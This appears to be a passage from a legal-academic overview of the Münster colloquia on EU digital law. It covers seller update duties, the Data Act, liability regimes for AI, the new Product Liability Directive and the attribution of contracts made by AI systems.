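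In *Smart Products* (2022), Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer call this approach innovative. In sales law, the seller's liability has traditionally depended on whether the goods were sound when the buyer received them. The update duty extends the seller's responsibility well beyond that moment. Schulte-Nölke titled a section of his chapter in the same book "A step by step farewell to the law of the Roman aediles". The aediles were magistrates who oversaw Rome's markets, and their rules on hidden defects shaped European sales law for two thousand years.

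The three editors are more critical of the details. The shop must provide updates that often only the manufacturer or software company can produce, and the editors suggest that this may be the most burdensome flaw in the rules. A shop that has to compensate its customer can seek redress further up the supply chain, but national law determines how. The buyer may have no claim against the company that could produce the update.

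A consumer can also easily lose her right to updates. The directives allow a trader to depart from the usual standard if it specifically tells her so and she separately agrees. In practice, the editors write, the trader needs only a prepared text and a box for her to tick.

The directives also do not determine when a seller must pay damages. If an outdated lock lets a burglar in, for example, the seller's liability for the loss varies between member states. Ending the contract may not help much if the buyer cannot find a comparable product. The editors think damages would do more to make traders perform properly. The Commission's digital content proposal included a basic rule on damages, but the legislature removed it.

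The Digital Content Directive also lets a supplier change a continuing service, such as by replacing an old version with a new one, if the contract allows this for a valid reason and the consumer bears no additional cost. The editors point out that "additional cost" is unclear when the consumer provides data instead of money. A request for more personal information after an upgrade may or may not count as one. Schulze covered the German versions of the rules on updates and modifications in his *Handkommentar* on the BGB.

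### The Data Act

The lock also records when the door opens, and the manufacturer usually holds those records. The buyer may want to see them or give them to a repair firm. In 2017, participants in the third colloquium asked whether the EU should treat data as property. The University of Münster's *Trading Data in the Digital Economy* (2017) lists talks on intellectual property, the economics of property rights and compulsory licences. Ownership fits data badly because one company can use data without leaving any less for others. Lohsse and colleagues wrote in 2020 that not all assets need an owner, though all need management.

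The Data Act relies on access rights and contracts instead. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and most of it has applied since September 2025. Users of a connected product can demand the data it generates and have the company holding the data pass it to somebody else. The University of Münster's *Private Law and the Data Act* (2024) describes this as a triangle between data holder, user and data recipient. For a connected lock, these could be the manufacturer, the owner and a repair firm. The Act also restricts unfair terms that one business imposes on another and makes it easier to change cloud provider. In the volume's introduction, "The Data Act", Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer call the Act "a cornerstone for the European data economy".

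Many of the companies that must now share data have never written a contract for doing so. Article 41 of the Data Act therefore requires the Commission to recommend model terms for data sharing and standard clauses for cloud contracts, which nobody is obliged to use. The tenth colloquium, on 27 and 28 November 2025, was about these terms and clauses. The University of Münster's *Model Contract Clauses under the Data Act* (2025) lists a talk by Schulte-Nölke on a German ministry's model terms for data from farm machinery. Friedrich Graf von Westphalen, a practising lawyer, was to test some of the Commission's clauses against German law on standard terms, which matters to any company that copies an official model and assumes that a German court will accept it.

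The programme listed Schulze, then 77, for the concluding remarks. He had spent much of the 2000s working on model rules that scholars offered to legislators. The new clauses are also optional, but they come from the Commission and are meant for companies to use in their contracts.

### *EU Digital Law* and other books

Schulze and Staudenmayer also edit *EU Digital Law*, an article-by-article commentary on EU legislation. The first edition came out in 2020, a year after the two directives. The second edition, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2025), has 1,133 pages and covers eight EU laws. According to the publisher's description, it includes a regulation on online intermediaries and the parts of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act that matter for private law. Both acts date from 2022, after the first edition. They matter to contract lawyers because many consumers now buy through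 a platform that is neither the seller nor the manufacturer.

With the Italian lawyer Alberto De Franceschi, Schulze edited *Harmonizing Digital Contract Law* (2023), on the effects of the two 2019 directives and the regulation of online platforms. Both had earlier served on the scientific committee of a conference near Treviso in April 2018, according to DIMT's *Digital Revolution* (2018), and had edited a book on the conference's subjects, including data protection, blockchain and virtual currencies.

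### The tie to the Commission

Schulze has done much of this work with an official who was responsible for contract law at the Commission. The arrangement benefits a university because speakers can learn what the drafters of a law intended and make suggestions to somebody who can act on them. It also helps to explain how Münster could hold one of the first expert meetings on the Data Act on the day the law came into force.

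The disadvantage is that the Commission has a large say in the discussion. Staudenmayer helps to organise the meetings, regularly speaks in the opening session and chairs the panel, and the subjects follow the Commission's plans. The introductions of 2020 and 2022 state that they express only personal opinions and do not bind the Commission. This disclaimer protects the Commission but does not make it easier for its officials to publicly criticise its policy under their own names.

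The introductions contain criticism, especially of the tick-box rule and of the choice to make the seller responsible for updates. But some of it concerns changes the Parliament and the governments made to the Commission's draft, such as removing the rule on damages. On data as payment, the 2020 introduction follows each main objection with a reply. The University of Münster's printed programme, *Data as Counter-Performance* (2019), lists nobody from the European Data Protection Supervisor, although the panel included people from a German data protection foundation and the European consumer organisation BEUC.

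The series has received some coverage in law journals. The *European Review of Private Law* published a piece on the 2016 meeting, and *MMR*, a German journal of IT law, published Kazeeva's *Book review* (2021) of the 2020 volume. The individual authors have more freedom than the editors. Václav Janeček and Gianclaudio Malgieri's chapter in the 2020 book, for example, is titled "Data Extra Commercium", after the Roman law term for things that nobody may buy or sell.

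## Liability and contracts for artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2026

In April 2018, at the fourth Münster colloquium, Schulze and his co-organisers turned to non-contractual liability, the law that determines when one person must pay for harm to another. A cyclist knocked down by a driverless taxi, for example, would have to rely on it because she has no contract with the taxi company, the car's manufacturer or the firm that supplied its traffic data. Apart from product liability and a few other areas, this is still mostly national law.

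### Fault, product and strict liability

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Wendehorst 2022) sorts Europe's liability rules by the reason they require for moving a loss from the victim to somebody else. Christiane Wendehorst is a law professor in Vienna whose ideas went into a 2019 report by a European Commission expert group.

Under fault liability, a person must pay for harm they cause carelessly or intentionally. Under product liability, a producer must pay even if it was careful, but only if the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Strict liability requires neither fault nor a defect. The operator of a railway or an aircraft, for example, must generally pay for the harm it causes, with few defences beyond an extraordinary outside event.

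In the cyclist's case, the taxi company serviced the car and installed every update, so it was not at fault. Experts examine the software but cannot explain why the car braked late, because its behaviour came from machine learning and not from rules that a programmer wrote. The cyclist therefore cannot prove a defect either, and she can get compensation only under strict liability.

Strict liability covers different machines in different member states. In Germany, the holder of a vehicle is liable for traffic accidents regardless of fault and must carry insurance. The University of Würzburg notes that this would in theory also apply to fully automated vehicles, but a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot on the pavement might have no such rule to rely on.

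### The argument of 2019

Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019) open *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* with the history of liability, the part closest to Schulze's original field. Until the nineteenth century, liability depended on fault with very few exceptions. When sparks from steam trains damaged fields and forests, legislators made the railways pay even if no one had been careless. They later did the same for cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power stations, and added compulsory insurance, limits on liability and public compensation funds.

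The authors see two new difficulties. A system that learns may do something nobody could have predicted, and in a network of many firms it may be impossible to find out what caused the harm. One of their examples is a farm pump that uses sensors in the field and software in the cloud to decide when to water the plants. If the pump floods a neighbour's land, the fault may lie in the pump, a sensor or the software. Wendehorst uses a similar example, a garden watering system, to show how strict liability can help the victim. The victim may never learn which component failed, but the water certainly came from the pipes, so whoever is strictly liable for the system must pay.

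They then ask who should make the rules. Differing national laws would hinder trade in smart products, and a worldwide treaty was unlikely while China and the United States were competing for leadership in AI. The EU was the remaining option, although it had very little experience with strict liability for anything other than products.

It was unclear whether software counted as a product under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985. The authors thought that product liability would not be enough even with that question settled. Many risks depend on how, and how much, somebody uses an AI system, and are hard to trace to a defect. The system also keeps changing as it learns. The authors therefore favoured adding strict liability for the operator, who runs the system, or for its user.

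The paper calls the argument that an operator cannot be responsible for something nobody could foresee "highly doubtful", because the operator created the increased risk by running the system and benefited from doing so. Similarly, a railway company could not predict which spark would start a fire.

The authors admit that the proposal has drawbacks. A general clause on dangerous AI could cover new inventions without further legislation, but its wording would be vague, and a careless draft might make people strictly liable for every use of AI on a smartphone. Rules for one sector at a time, such as road traffic or medical products, are more precise and can build on experience, but they come late because legislators must first assess and debate each new risk. Strict liability for self-driving cars or household robots would probably not be workable without voluntary or compulsory insurance.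 Insurers would want to know whether small claims are excluded and whether liability is capped. If liability costs too much, firms may not make smart products and customers may not buy them.

Lohsse and colleagues prefer rules for particular sectors to a general clause. They cautiously conclude that some combination of carefully adjusted traditional rules will probably suffice, without completely new concepts. Their reasoning is not quite consistent. Early in the introduction they say it is "far from sure" that strict liability suits AI at all, but some pages later they give reasons for imposing it on operators. They leave the hardest work, choosing the sectors and fitting the layers together, to others.

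### Producers or operators

Gerhard Wagner, a private law specialist in Berlin, put more emphasis on the producer's liability in "Robot Liability", his chapter in the same volume. The driver of an ordinary car decides how fast to go and when to brake, but in a driverless car those decisions depend on the manufacturer's software, which the manufacturer can also improve through updates. Wagner concludes that autonomy moves control from users to manufacturers, and that liability should move with it. Making manufacturers pay for accidents gives them a reason to write safer software, whereas passengers can do little to prevent accidents except travel less.

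This is a good argument about prevention, but it does not solve the cyclist's problem. She can easily find the taxi company, which has insurance, but to claim against the manufacturer she must prove a defect. A combined approach could make the operator pay first and let it, or its insurer, recover the money from the manufacturer. But the operator would have to prove the defect that the cyclist could not. If nobody can prove it, the operator bears the loss, even though it did not write the software. Lohsse and his co-authors called the question of who should bear the final cost one "of key importance", but they did not answer it.

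Wendehorst narrows the gap by dividing operators into two kinds. The frontend operator, here the taxi company, deploys the system. The backend operator continuously controls features that matter for safety, for instance by supplying updates or cloud services. The backend operator is often the manufacturer, so the party Wagner had in mind can be held liable without first proving a defect.

However, she would limit strict liability to a fairly small group of machines. A robot vacuum cleaner rarely hurts anyone by itself. If it trips an elderly resident of a retirement home, either the home was careless to run it there at that hour or the machine was defective, and the older rules can deal with both. Making every office with a robot cleaner strictly liable, and requiring it to buy insurance, would in her words benefit "no one but the insurance industry". Large cleaning machines, lawnmowers and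 delivery vehicles in public places are more dangerous, but they are equally dangerous with a human at the controls, so she thinks strict liability should not be restricted to AI. This is a difficulty for any liability law that starts from the technology, and the 2019 introduction did not resolve it.

Wendehorst also discusses harm that involves no physical injury. If a bank clerk carelessly miscalculates a customer's credit score, the clerk or the bank is usually liable. If software makes the same mistake, possibly nobody is liable, because the bank can show that it bought the system from a recognised supplier and monitored it properly. She proposes a form of vicarious liability that would make a business liable for its AI much as it is for its employees. The editors had listed vicarious liability among the traditional concepts that could help, but did not develop the idea.

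### From the Parliament's draft to the Commission's

In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution with a complete draft regulation on AI liability. The draft was close to the operator liability that the 2019 introduction had considered. Operators of "high-risk" systems would be strictly liable and have to carry insurance. These rules covered both kinds of operator in Wendehorst's scheme, although product liability took precedence for the backend operator. Operators of all other AI systems would be liable unless they proved they had taken proper care.

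The annex meant to list the high-risk systems was blank. Wendehorst writes that an earlier version had met heavy resistance because of its inconsistencies, and that agreeing on a better one may have been too difficult. So the choice of sectors, which the three editors had called the main task, was still open.

She found other faults in the draft. It made no exception for consumers, so owners of smart lawnmowers might have had to prove that they had installed every update. It also covered some economic losses without physical harm, so on her reading, a job applicant whom recruitment software had rejected for good reasons could have claimed compensation for the lost salary.

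The Commission took a different course and, on 28 September 2022, proposed a revised Product Liability Directive and a separate AI Liability Directive. The second proposal kept fault as the basis of a claim, which, as the German think tank cep pointed out, distinguished it from product liability. To make fault-based claims easier to pursue in court, it would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. That would not have helped the cyclist against a taxi company that had done everything properly. The proposal left strict liability for operators and compulsory insurance to be considered in a review some years later.

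Seven weeks after the proposals came out, lawyers met at Münster to discuss them. The programme, the University of Münster's *Liability for AI* (2022), describes the meeting as the first expert event on the subject. Wendehorst spoke on whether product or operator liability was the better approach, and other talks covered causation, insurance and how several liable parties should share compensation. The panel included a ministry official, an insurers' representative and a consumer advocate, Frederico Oliveira da Silva of BEUC. He later called the proposed AI Liability Directive "an obstacle course for consumers" in the title of his chapter. The programme listed Schulze for the concluding remarks.

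In their introduction to the resulting book, *Liability for AI*, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2023) discuss the response to AI under the headings "holistic", "targeted" and "coherent" approach. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called the Commission's plan half-hearted and its two directives insufficiently coordinated. He considered the contrast between a fault-based directive and a supposedly strict one fictional, because both would depend mainly on disclosure of evidence and narrow presumptions. He wanted a single regulation with the same rules for every member state.

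### What became law

According to Mayrhofer in *Product Liability in the Age of AI*, talks on the AI Liability Directive stopped in 2023 pending the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI safety, while the product liability proposal moved quickly. The Council agreed its negotiating position on that proposal in June, and the Parliament agreed its own in October.

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, became law in autumn 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

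The new directive settles an open question by treating software, including AI, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after it enters use. *All Agents Created Equal?* (2023) explains that the Commission's draft had already included this factor, along with cybersecurity requirements and the effect of other products used with the one in question. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it comes from an update under the manufacturer's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

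These rules considerably improve the cyclist's position. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose its records. It will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the car obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. If it shows that the car was as safe as people are entitled to expect, she must again rely on national law and the taxi company's liability.

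The European Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

The EU therefore adopted about half of the 2019 argument. It acted at European level, adjusted a traditional concept rather than inventing a new one, and dealt with learning systems and complicated evidence much as the editors had hoped. But it did not adopt strict liability for operators, which they had thought necessary because many risks do not come from a defect. That liability, and most of the related insurance, still depends on national law. The editors had also warned that sector rules lag behind technology, but revising a general directive was slow too. The Commission set up its expert group in 2018, and the new rules apply only eight years later.

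### Contracts made by AI

Schulze returned to contract law at the ninth colloquium in January 2025. A contract normally requires two parties who intend to be bound, and software has no intentions in the ordinary legal sense. If a café lets an AI system reorder its supplies, and the system orders 4,000 kilograms of coffee instead of 40, a court must decide whether anyone made that order and, if so, whether the café must pay for it.

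*AI-Contracting*, the volume that followed in 2026, considers several answers to the question of whose declaration it is. The law could treat the AI as a legal person, as an agent of its user or as a tool. Legal personality had attracted attention in 2017, when the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots. In her 2022 work on liability, Wendehorst thought it would complicate matters more than resolve them, because a robot would need money or insurance before anyone could usefully sue it. Sebastian Schwamberger's chapter also rejects personality for AI. It rules out the developer as "too far away" from the contract and attributes the declaration to the operator, within limits set by reasonable expectations.

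The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) takes a similar view in its Model Law on Automated Contracting of 2024, which states can adopt as law. The parties may agree in advance to whom the system's action belongs. If they have not, it belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, which in the example is the café.

Attribution alone would make the café pay for 100 times the coffee it wanted. The model law therefore has a separate rule on unexpected actions. The supplier cannot rely on the order if the café could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the café did not expect it. A supplier who has delivered 40 kilograms every month for years should notice the error, but a new supplier who knows nothing about the café may be entitled to deliver all 4,000 kilograms.

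Courts had already dealt with simpler versions of this problem. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed a shop to cancel a sale on the ground of mistake because faulty software had advertised a laptop at €245 instead of the €2,650 the shop had set. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020, trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The majority asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and held that the platform had no right to reverse the trades. That test works for a program that follows fixed instructions but is much less useful for a system that has learned its pricing from data, because the system's programmer may never have thought about the price.

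Wendehorst's chapter, which discusses the Singapore case, separates three questions: who operates the system, whether the system as a whole acts for that person, and whether this particular output does. The café might be responsible for its ordering system in general but not for one absurd order. The discussion at Münster included her draft "Principles for AI in Contracting", according to the University of Vienna's *Christiane Wendehorst as a speaker at the 9th Münster Colloquium* (2025). Thomas Rüfner's chapter considers a refrigerator that orders food by mistake and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a text to manipulate the AI that reads it. The older law on fraud and threats assumes that the victim is human.

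AI shopping agents also raise questions about two consumer protections: the information a business must give before a contract and the right of withdrawal. Lawyers designed both for a person who reads a notice and may later regret a purchase. When an agent reads the notice, it is unclear whether the consumer has received the information.

As in the liability projects, Schulze co-wrote the book's introduction and was scheduled to give the colloquium's concluding remarks. The introduction covers AI as a contracting party, attribution and consumer contracts, and its conclusion deals with the follow-up to the UN model law. According to the programme for *AI-Contracting*, the closing panel, which included representatives of consumers, small firms and retailers, debated whether the EU should implement the model law.

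So far the Commission has chosen a softer instrument. According to its *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*, an expert group on AI contracting was due to start work in July 2026. The group is to help develop model contract terms and guidance for firms choosing an AI contracting system, with particular attention to small businesses. Model terms could establish in advance who pays for a mistaken order between the café and its regular supplier, provided both have adopted them.
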